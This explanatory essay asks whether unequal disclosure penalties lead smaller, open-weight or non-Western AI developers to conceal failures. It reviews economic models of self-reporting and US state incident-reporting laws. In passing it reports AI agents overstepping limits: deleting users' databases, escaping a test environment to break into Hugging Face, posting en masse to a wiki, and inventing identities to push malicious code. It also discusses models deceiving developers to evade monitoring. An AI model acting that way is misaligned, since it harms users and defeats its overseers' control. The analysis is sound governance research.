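# Do unequal penalties for disclosed failures push AI developers toward concealment?

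## What counts as disclosing an AI failure, and what counts as a penalty?

A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) is often the first to know when one of its systems goes wrong, and sometimes the only one. It can publish what it knows, tell a regulator, tell a private body in confidence, or keep quiet. Governments and other developers want the information because the same flaw may exist in other systems. But a company that admits a failure may face a lawsuit, a fine or the loss of customers. Some people in the debate over AI governance claim that smaller labs, developers that publish their models for anyone to download, and developers outside the West lose more by admitting a failure than the large American companies do, and therefore admit less.

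### Failures

An AI failure is an event or test result in which an AI system caused harm, broke out of its limits or showed a dangerous flaw. For example, by July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and entire operational databases without their consent, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor. The same month, OpenAI models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026).

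The third case is a bad test result. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 122 trials with internet access deliberately switched on. The agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of the trials. Some invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of that summer's events, attributes the lack of harm solely to this refusal.

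Many researchers use a narrower term, "AI incident". *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an event in which an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to harm. That definition would leave out a dangerous test result that harmed no one. A wider definition that includes such results is better for studying concealment, because a near miss inside a laboratory is the easiest kind of failure to keep secret.

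### Disclosure

Disclosure is a developer's own report of a failure. News stories, victims' complaints and government test reports don't count, however much they reveal.

The public is one of three audiences to which developers can disclose failures. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for announcing cases where its models behaved in ways it had not intended. OpenAI also released six reports on behaviour from the previous six months, which Fried and Sabin (2026) covered as news the same day in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

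Developers may also disclose failures to a regulator, which may not make them public. Allmendinger and colleagues note that under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The European Commission has tried to make reporting less frightening. Its template for the most capable models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A developer can also disclose the same failure to both audiences. OpenAI, for example, told both the public and the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in.

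The remaining audience for a disclosure is a confidential body such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information with one another. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum hopes to admit other frontier companies, but as of May 2026 it had no small or Chinese labs. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this ongoing sharing of information from incident reporting, which it defines as a formal notice to an authority after a specific event. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest a variant in which developers see one another's reports with names removed, though they concede that readers could sometimes guess the developer from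 the tests described.

Disclosure can be voluntary or compulsory, and voluntary promises can be weak. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), a page from a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gives examples of both. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than a stated level of protection. Google DeepMind only "aims to share information" with authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated material risk. The page also lists a Chinese rule, in force since January 2023, that requires deepfake services to remove illegal content and report it to the Cyberspace Administration of China. A Chinese developer that publishes nothing may therefore have told its government a good deal, even though an outside observer would count it as silent.

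A count of disclosures depends on which audience it considers. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 9,001 AI incidents with the filings of 328 companies that must tell US investors about their material risks. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of these. This low rate may not mean they concealed the rest, because US securities law requires them to disclose only what a reasonable investor would think important, and a company may leave an incident out of its filings but describe it at length on its own website.

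### Concealment

Concealment is withholding, delaying or distorting information the developer has about a failure. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall studied how tobacco, drug and chemical companies handled evidence of risk. They identified four types of practice from that history that could also obscure AI risks.

**Information generation** is influence over what research a company does and how. Its extreme form is deciding not to test. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously at all. This is not strictly concealment, since the developer has no knowledge to withhold, but the motive may be the same. For a developer who fears exposure, not testing also has an advantage over hiding a bad result, because it leaves no document for a court or a journalist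 to find later. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes similar behavior in cyber insurance, where insurers and policyholders sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and hide forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

**Information visibility** concerns who can see the findings, inside and outside the company. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers had reconstructed the deleted pages and published a report before OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework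 within weeks*.

**Perceived information credibility** covers attempts to influence how much others trust the evidence and how they interpret it. The tobacco industry spent decades producing studies meant to cast doubt on the harm of smoking, and AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* compares this history to AI firms' growing secrecy about their own safety research. These sources report nothing so blatant by an AI developer, but developers can give the first account of a failure. Lemieux and Abouzeid observe that the organisation running an agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing. For example, when Claude models got into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic first attributed this more to faults in the test set-up than to faults in the models. That explanation may be convenient for Anthropic, but it may also be correct.

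**Information acknowledgment**, the last of the four, is the practice of avoiding or limiting recognition that a risk exists. A developer might decide that an event does not meet the legal definition of a serious incident, and so file nothing. This can be hard to distinguish from honest doubt about whether the definition applies. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had submitted no formal report on an incident named after RubyGems, a registry of software packages. The AI Office nevertheless knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Bastians and Herbosch think the missing report may be partly due to legal uncertainty about what the Act requires, so the evidence is too weak to call it concealment.

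### Penalties

The penalties for a failure come from many sources. Regulators impose fines, and people who suffered harm sue. Customers cancel contracts, and investors ask for better terms or decide not to invest. A government may ban a product from official devices or the whole country. Newspapers print unflattering stories, and organisations that grade AI companies lower their safety ratings.

The penalty a company faces depends partly on who was hurt. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted their incidents by the kind of harm and checked whether the company's filings mentioned that kind of risk. The filings did so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. The researchers explain this by saying that when a harm is spread over everyone, no single victim can hold the company to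 account. If they are right, two developers of the same size and nationality could disclose equally serious failures and face very different penalties.

The disclosure penalty, or D, is everything a developer loses because it disclosed a failure. It excludes losses the developer would have suffered anyway. Suppose a model deletes a customer's database and the customer sues. The customer already knew about the loss and would have sued whether or not the developer published a report, so the cost of the lawsuit is a penalty for the failure and not part of D. Similarly, if a government bans an application because its maker is based in a rival country, and no admission prompted the ban, the maker's losses are not part of D. A list of fines and bans is therefore weak evidence about D until someone shows what the developer would have lost by staying silent.

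The concealment penalty, H, is everything a developer loses if a failure it hid is later discovered, and the discovery probability, p, is the chance of that discovery. In the wiki case, p was evidently not small, because the agents had written on a public website whose edit history survived the deletion of the pages.

### The developers

The claim concerns four groups. Frontier incumbents are the large, established US companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Smaller labs have less money, fewer staff and usually fewer lawyers. Open-weight releasers publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can run, test and alter it. Non-Western developers are based outside North America, Europe and their close allies, and most of the evidence about them concerns China.

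These groups overlap heavily. Moonshot and DeepSeek are both Chinese and open-weight. Alibaba, one of the world's largest technology companies, is also Chinese and has released open weights. In 2024 Kolt and colleagues named EleutherAI, a small research group, and Meta, a frontier incumbent, as examples of organisations that release their weights. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, fits none of the groups well. It is far too big to be a small lab, has no reputation for careful disclosure, and is not on the Frontier Model Forum's list of members.

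If DeepSeek suffers a larger penalty than OpenAI for a similar failure, the cause could therefore be its nationality, its open weights, its size or some mixture of these. Separating these causes would require comparing developers that differ in fewer ways, such as a Chinese and a European developer that both release open weights and whose models have the same flaw.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim that unequal penalties push some developers toward concealment has three links:

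1. The penalties differ. For the same failure, a smaller, open-weight or non-Western developer loses more by disclosing than a frontier incumbent does.
2. Developers expect the difference.
3. Disclosure falls as a result.

Any link can hold while the next one fails. Small labs might be penalized more heavily but not know it, because they have never seen it happen to a similar lab. Or they might expect harsh penalties and disclose anyway, because the law requires it or because users would find the flaw within days. The first link is the easiest to look for, but proving it alone would not show that unequal penalties push labs toward concealment.

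There is some evidence that developers in general fear penalties. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses value if participants fear regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. But the Forum's members are frontier incumbents and their close peers, the companies that are supposedly penalized lightly, and they have an interest in lighter rules. Their statement supports the idea that D matters, but it is not evidence about whether D is unequal.

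A developer may disclose no failures for several other reasons, and perhaps the most serious is that it does not know about them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path into a public database as a series of filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it before anyone can disclose it. Even rich companies miss failures at these early stages. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its disclosed cases, and that Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents. A lab with a fraction of the staff presumably misses more. Differences in detection also produce surveillance bias, in which a developer looks worse than others because it searches harder for its own failures.

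A developer may also have no legal duty to report. The strictest rules apply to makers of the most capable models, and even these rules have gaps. According to The Next Web, the wiki episode fitted neither of the categories for which the EU's code of practice sets deadlines.

A developer may also have no failure to disclose. If its model is too weak to break into another company's servers, it has no break-in to report. This would explain why the most dramatic disclosures of 2026 came from frontier developers, but it becomes less convincing as other developers' models catch up. It also does little to explain silence about ordinary harms to users, which mediocre models can cause too.

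Finally, developers may worry that disclosure will help their competitors. Kolt and colleagues note that a report can give away commercially sensitive details, so a developer may hold back unless its rivals will be equally exposed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, cites the precedent of the Biological Weapons Convention, where concern for intellectual property led to under-reporting. Losing ground to competitors is a harm that can follow from disclosure, but nobody imposes it as a punishment. The worry should weigh less on open-weight releasers, who have already given away the model itself. If they turn out to be especially secretive about failures, trade secrets are probably not the main reason.

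Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour for AI developers, a rule that reduces or removes penalties for those who report under set conditions. Such a rule could help show whether a lab is silent because it expects punishment or because it has no monitoring. A lab that expects punishment should report more once the rule takes effect, while a lab with no monitoring would initially have nothing more to report.

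## When does hiding a failure cost a developer less than disclosing it?

A developer that finds a failure before anyone else does can disclose it or hide it. If it discloses the failure, it is fairly certain to face the disclosure penalty, D. If it hides the failure, it faces the concealment penalty, H, only if the failure comes out.

Economists worked through this choice long ago, with pollution and workplace safety in mind. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled people and firms that have caused some harm and must decide whether to tell the authorities. Those who report pay a fixed penalty, and the authority leaves them alone afterwards. The authority examines a random share of everyone else and imposes a larger penalty on the offenders it catches. Someone who cares only about the average loss will report if the penalty for reporting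 is no larger than the penalty for hiding multiplied by the chance of detection. For an AI developer, the condition for disclosing is:

D < p × H

where p is the discovery probability. If the two sides are equal the developer has no reason to prefer either course, and Kaplow and Shavell assume that it tells the truth. They also show that the condition is the same for accidents as for deliberate acts, which matters here because most AI failures are accidents.

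In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a single authority sets both penalties and decides how hard to investigate. For an AI developer, the penalties D and H are the sum of uncoordinated responses from courts, regulators, customers, investors and journalists. The developer still has to make the same comparison, even if it can only guess at the numbers.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars.

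| Developer | D | H | p | p × H | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier incumbent | 20 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | Disclose |
| Small lab | 40 | 60 | 0.3 | 18 | Hide |
| Open-weight releaser | 40 | 60 | 0.8 | 48 | Disclose |
| Small lab, with D cut to 20 | 20 | 60 | 0.3 | 18 | Hide |

The small lab and the open-weight releaser both face a disclosure penalty twice as large as the incumbent's, but only the small lab hides, so a large D alone doesn't produce concealment. Cutting the small lab's D to the incumbent's level doesn't produce disclosure either, because 20 is still more than 18. The lab hides because discovery is unlikely, and the unequal penalty doesn't change its choice. It would disclose only if D fell below 18 or p rose above one third.

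The unequal penalty affects the outcome only over a certain range of p. With H at 60, a developer whose D is 20 discloses once p passes one third, and a developer whose D is 40 discloses once p passes two thirds. Below one third both hide, and above two thirds both disclose. Between those values, the difference in penalties decides the outcome. If the small lab's p were 0.5, for example, it would hide at a D of 40 and disclose at a D of 20, as the claim about unequal penalties requires.

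Harsher treatment also doesn't push a lab toward concealment if it raises both penalties in proportion. Suppose courts and customers punish small labs twice as hard for everything, so that D is 40 and H is 120. At a p of 0.5, a small lab compares a penalty of 40 for disclosing with an expected penalty of 60 for hiding, and discloses. The incumbent, comparing 20 with 30, does the same. The claim holds only if the penalty for disclosure, relative to the penalty for concealment, is higher for small labs than for incumbents. If a small lab suffered terribly after a journalist exposed it, that is evidence of a high H, which is a reason to disclose.

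A developer's p can vary from one failure to another. A value of 0.8 is plausible for a flaw in an open-weight model, since anyone can download the model and test it. But downloading the weights won't reveal that an agent broke out of its test environment on the developer's own computers a month before release. An open-weight developer might therefore disclose flaws in its published models but hide incidents in its own laboratory.

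H varies too, because it depends partly on whether anyone can prove the developer knew about the flaw. If outsiders find the flaw but have no evidence that the developer found it first, they will probably treat the developer like any other company with a flawed product, so hiding the test result adds little to its losses.

Kaplow and Shavell give three explanations for why people stay silent in practice:

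- The discount for reporting may be too small.
- People may underestimate the penalty or the chance of detection, or not realise what they have done. A firm may not know, for example, that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance.
- Some people know that they are especially unlikely to get caught.

Only the discount for reporting relates to D, and that discount can be too small without any inequality between developers. An incumbent with a D of 20 and a p of 0.3 would also hide the failure.

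Kaplow and Shavell think discounts are often too small. In their model, the discount must equal H multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. With H at 60, the open-weight releaser needs a 20% discount to make disclosure worthwhile, while the small lab needs 70%. If small labs are harder to catch, offering every developer the same discount won't make them all equally willing to disclose.

### A developer that either penalty would bankrupt

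Kaplow and Shavell cap the penalty at the offender's wealth, because a company can't lose more than it has. A poor developer therefore faces a low maximum penalty, even for hiding a serious failure.

Suppose a lab is worth 30, the penalty for a disclosed failure (D) is 40, the penalty for a hidden failure that is discovered (H) is 60, and the chance of discovery (p) is 0.8. If the lab discloses, it loses all 30. If it hides the failure, it has an 80% chance of losing all 30, for an expected loss of 24, so it hides. A developer rich enough to pay either penalty in full would disclose. Any lab that either penalty would bankrupt does better by hiding whenever p is less than 1. Raising H doesn't change the choice of the lab worth 30, because it can't lose more than that. Cutting D makes disclosure its better choice only if D falls below 24.

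In this example, everyone else treats both developers identically, yet the result closely resembles what the claim describes, since small labs hide failures and large ones don't. The small lab loses less money by disclosing than the large one does (30 against 40), so its penalty looks lighter if we compare fines, but it is far heavier as a share of the company. I don't expect people who argue about the claim to agree on which measure to use, so studies should report both.

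The people who run a company can lose things that the company can't. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the threat of prison for failing to report can lead people to report even where fines have reached their limit, and that nobody who reports has to serve the sentence. Concern for their reputation may have a similar effect on founders. Investors might back a founder whose last company failed after an honest disclosure but refuse to back one whose company failed after a cover-up.

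### Developers with a lead to lose

So far we have assumed that D is larger for the small lab, but there is a theoretical case that for at least one kind of failure it is larger for the leaders. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab whose tests turn up verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. In the model, a public warning lets others defend themselves, for instance by patching software, and this benefits the lab because an accident would hurt it too. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often than less advanced ones, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. A lab with a valuable lead loses more when a rival speeds up than a lab without one.

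In Ding's numerical illustration, an advanced laboratory loses 3 units when a rival accelerates, and a less advanced one loses 1 unit. Advanced laboratories then publish about 18% of their dangerous findings, and less advanced ones publish about 28%. If a laboratory loses 3 units by preparing the report, a less advanced laboratory publishes, but an advanced one with the same evidence does not.

Ding assumes that leaders lose more but doesn't measure whether they do. The argument also applies only to findings that hint at technical progress. News that a model deleted a customer's database, for example, is unlikely to make a rival hurry. If the lead is too large for anyone to close, news of it discourages rivals and the effect reverses.

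Disclosure can also bring benefits, which reduce D. Ding recalls that in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If that description was right, the warning also served as advertising. A small lab gets no such benefit from disclosing that its chatbot gives users bad medical advice, which supports the claim.

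In the illustration, adding a confidential reporting channel that rivals can't see raises the share of dangerous findings that advanced laboratories report from 18% to 31%, and the share that other laboratories report from 28% to 33%. The Frontier Model Forum wouldn't work as such a channel because its members are one another's rivals.

### What outsiders infer from silence

The condition D < p × H assumes that silence doesn't hurt the developer until the failure comes out. In theory, it should hurt the developer even before then, because customers and regulators can draw conclusions from it.

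*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey, traces the classic argument for voluntary disclosure to two 1981 papers, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom. Suppose five labs have tested their models and found 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious failures. Each can prove its number at no cost, and customers know the range but not which lab is which. If all five stay silent, customers assume that each has the average, 2. The labs with 0 and 1 gain by publishing, so they publish. Customers now assume that each silent lab has 3, the average of those left, so the lab with 2 publishes. The average of the remaining pair is 3.5, so the lab with 3 publishes too. Only the worst lab is still silent, and customers can infer that it found 4 failures. Economists call this unravelling.

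Unravelling would make disclosure laws unnecessary if it worked in practice, but it depends on strong assumptions, and Dranove and Jin list several that often fail. Customers have to notice that a company hasn't disclosed something and draw the right conclusion. Restaurants, for example, have not usually displayed their hygiene reports until the law made them. Companies may also fear that disclosure will damage the whole industry, which is how Dranove and Jin explain why no cigarette maker, even one with less harmful cigarettes, wanted to discuss long-term harm. And a company with a good record today may worry that it will have to publish a worse one later.

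A penalty for disclosing can also stop unravelling, though a small one may not be enough. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical paper, the penalty must be large enough that disclosing would leave some firms worse off than revealing the worst possible news without a penalty.

For AI, the most important weak point is probably the assumption that every lab knows its own failures. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect only their company's share price. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises Dye's model as one in which someone with evidence can pretend to have none, and someone without evidence can't prove they lack it. In Jung and Kwon's 1988 model, the audience also doesn't know whether the company has anything to report.

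Unravelling stops early if the example also includes five labs that have never tested their models. Nobody knows how many failures these labs have, so customers expect the average of 2 from each. The tested labs with 0, 1 and 2 failures still publish, but the labs with 3 and 4 can hide among the untested ones. The seven silent labs have an expected 17 failures between them, or about 2.4 each, so the lab with 3 would look worse if it disclosed. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes firms that hide in this way as riding on the coattails of those that don't know their own risk.

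This protection is worth more to small labs than to large ones. Few people would believe that a frontier incumbent with a large safety team had never tested its flagship model, but a lab with twelve employees can plausibly say that it had no time to test. Suspicion therefore raises the cost of silence for the incumbent much more than for the small lab. In the worked example, the small lab whose cost of disclosure, D, had fallen to 20 still hid the failure because hiding cost only 18. If silence had also cost it 3 in lost trust, the total would have been 21 and the lab would have disclosed.

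Silence can be a good sign when the law punishes companies for withholding bad news. In the model in *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016), companies that risk lawsuits for failing to disclose bad news make fewer positive announcements. Investors have less reason to be suspicious of a quiet company if it would have had to disclose anything serious. If that carries over to AI, a quiet quarter should be more reassuring when the developer has a strict legal duty to report.

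Many readers reason less carefully than the customers in these models. A reader who only counts published failures will rank the lab that disclosed 2 failures below the lab that hid 4. This is one way surveillance bias raises D for developers that look hard for their own failures.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A lab can also avoid choosing between disclosing and hiding a flaw by never finding out about it. Suppose the small lab's model has a serious flaw, and the public is half as harsh on a developer that honestly didn't know, so the lab would lose 30 instead of 60 if the flaw came out. With p at 0.3, the lab's expected loss is 9 if it doesn't know about the flaw, 18 if it hides it, and 40 if it discloses it. If lawmakers raise H to 140, the expected loss from hiding rises to 42, and a lab that knows about the flaw will disclose it. But the expected loss from ignorance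 is still 9, so the lab has a stronger reason than before not to look. These numbers leave out the main benefit of testing, which is that the lab can fix what it finds.

A duty to disclose may lead sellers to collect less information about quality, a result that the economists Dranove and Jin credit to Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), among others. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish all the results. They present this as a result about costly testing, but Polinsky and Shavell describe the 1985 model as one in which information costs nothing to acquire. The effect may therefore not depend on testing being expensive.

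In Polinsky and Shavell's model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to do. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes a good result and withholds a bad one. If disclosure is compulsory, it must publish either. Testing is worth more to the firm under the voluntary rule because it can withhold a bad result and because customers are suspicious of silence, which hurts firms that never tested. Under the compulsory rule, customers assume that a silent firm doesn't know how harmful its product is.

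The ten labs show both effects. Under the voluntary rule, the two worst tested labs hide their results, so customers assume about 2.4 failures for an untested lab and an average of about 1.6 across the five tested labs. Testing therefore improves a lab's standing on average. Under the compulsory rule, both figures are 2, so testing no longer brings this gain. Even then, firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model have some reason to test, because knowing the risk helps them set a better price.

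Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. The case for voluntary disclosure is that firms test more and so reveal more good news, which helps customers find safe products. This argument applies poorly to AI failures, because other developers and governments mostly want the bad news. The warning that mandatory disclosure can discourage testing applies better to AI.

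The liability rule also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules then have the same effect, because customers who expect full compensation don't care about the risk. An AI developer may do more harm than it can pay for, and much of that harm may fall on people who aren't its customers, so this result gives little reassurance about AI.

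A government could require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this would solve the problem if regulators knew which tests to demand, but their examples show how narrow such rules tend to be. American bicycle makers had to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test for fire resistance over 30 minutes but not for toxic smoke. AI regulators have a harder job, since the dangerous behaviour may be something nobody has thought to test for.

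Some writers on AI expect developers to respond in the same way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, suggests that developers may be more willing to host them if the findings stay unpublished. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to reveal stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards. These are reasonable predictions rather than measured results.

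The nearest measurement comes from medical devices. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption and released 6 million adverse event reports that it had withheld. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, but they attribute most of the fall to what companies learned about their competitors' products, not to companies losing the ability to withhold information themselves. They also measured innovation, not safety testing. Disclosing bad news clearly changed what companies did, but the study is weak evidence that it made them avoid looking for failures.

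### Observations that would test the claim

Few disclosures can't show that a lab fears punishment. The lab could also be silent because it expects nobody to find out, because it has too little money for a larger penalty to matter, or because it has never tested its model.

The following observations would support the claim that unequal penalties cause concealment:

- Developers disclose similar failures, and the smaller, open-weight or non-Western ones lose more as a result. Their losses are also larger relative to what they would have lost if someone else had exposed them.
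- Internal messages, court documents or interviews show staff deciding to keep quiet because of what happened to a similar developer that disclosed.
- Disclosures from one group fall after a member of that group suffers for a voluntary report. They don't fall after a journalist or regulator exposes a member, since that should make concealment look riskier.
- A safe harbour lowers D for one group, and the resulting increase in its reports is largest for failures with a middling chance of discovery.
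- When a confidential channel opens, small labs with no technical lead increase their reporting the most. In Ding's illustration the leaders do.

These would count against it:

- Developers with the same D disclose at different rates, and the rates follow p. For example, open-weight releasers are franker than closed labs of the same size about flaws in their published models, but no franker about incidents on their own computers.
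- Small labs go on hiding failures after their D has fallen to the level of the incumbents'.
- Developers that pay more for disclosing also pay proportionately more when someone exposes them.
- Inspectors or leaked records show that the silent labs had never looked for the failures in question.
- Rich and poor labs face the same D, H and p, and only the poor ones hide.
- Frontier incumbents are the most secretive about dangerous capabilities, while labs with no lead to protect publish them freely.

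## Do AI laws treat small and open-weight developers more harshly or more leniently?

On paper, American and European AI laws are mostly more lenient towards small developers. The strictest reporting duties apply only above a certain amount of computing power, and in the American laws the fines apply only above a certain revenue. Open-weight developers get less special treatment. However, Europe's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models can be a larger share of a small company's turnover than of a large one's.

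### Three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or fragment of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. That is about an eighth of the threshold, which few small labs can afford to cross.

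The definition also seems to exclude companies that adapt someone else's model. It counts the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a start-up that downloads an open-weight frontier model and trains it a little further probably isn't a frontier developer.

SB 53 singles out "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, but the penalty clause covers only the large ones. A frontier developer with revenues of $400 million that hid such an incident would break the law without risking the fine. The California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that these companies might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require new legislation.

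Revenue is an odd measure of size for this industry, because a lab that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing counts as small. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which informed the law, calls thresholds imperfect but necessary and advises governments to keep adjusting them. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions so that "large" means well-resourced.

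New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) largely copy California's law. They use the same two thresholds and fine only large developers for failing to report. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. They give developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, starting when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

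According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment cut the law's maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendment also used the revenue test instead of computing power to define "large" developers, so a lab with a huge computing budget but little revenue avoids the heavier duties.

Large developers have other obligations that smaller ones don't. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. New York and Illinois will make them pay for running the schemes. Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require an annual independent audit, which the other two states don't, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. New York exempts academic research at its universities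 altogether.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three states define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.
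3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Most failures that users encounter are not on this list. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted customers' databases, which caused losses but apparently no injury, and nothing suggests that it was trying to deceive OpenAI.

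None of the three laws exempts open-weight models, but the definition fits them poorly. Once a developer has published its weights, nobody needs permission to copy or alter them, so the first category covers little. The fourth concerns a developer's own controls and monitoring, which usually don't extend to a copy running on someone else's computer. The third could still apply to such a copy, because the laws refer to incidents involving a developer's models without specifying who must run them. But in California the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and an open-weight developer may never learn that it happened.

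### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law & AI analysis, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied this definition to the July 2026 break-in, in which OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under the three state laws, of which only California's was in force at the time.

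The first three categories require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur. That leaves the fourth, which applies only if every part of it is satisfied.

The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information, which might count as using deceptive techniques against their developer. But they may only have been trying to solve the task by any available means. Arnold and Llerena note that public accounts at the time didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

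The break-in happened during an evaluation, but the law's test exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI was testing whether its models could carry out cyberattacks in a closed environment and, as far as the two authors knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. This part of the definition is therefore arguably met.

**Increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest requirement to satisfy. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so the event fell far short of killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. Better hacking ability makes a disaster more possible, but so do most improvements in AI.

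A prosecutor could answer the last point by noting that the statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control as two ways catastrophic harm could occur, and that OpenAI's agents did both. But the prosecutor would still have to show that the event demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm, so OpenAI could have made a respectable case for filing nothing.

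A developer has to judge whether its model was deceptive, and what that implies about catastrophic risk, before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that governments need reports partly to answer those questions. The uncertainty is also harder on small developers, because a lab without lawyers may have to guess, while a large company can ask its lawyers for an opinion within hours.

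Even a compulsory report may contain very little. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena list many details of the break-in that such a report would leave out, such as how well OpenAI had secured the test environment, how long it took to notice the attack, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

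They also warn that companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones as long as reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, though this was a prediction they had not measured. Four months later, California sued OpenAI over the break-in (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). But Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so OpenAI might have been sued even if it had stayed silent.

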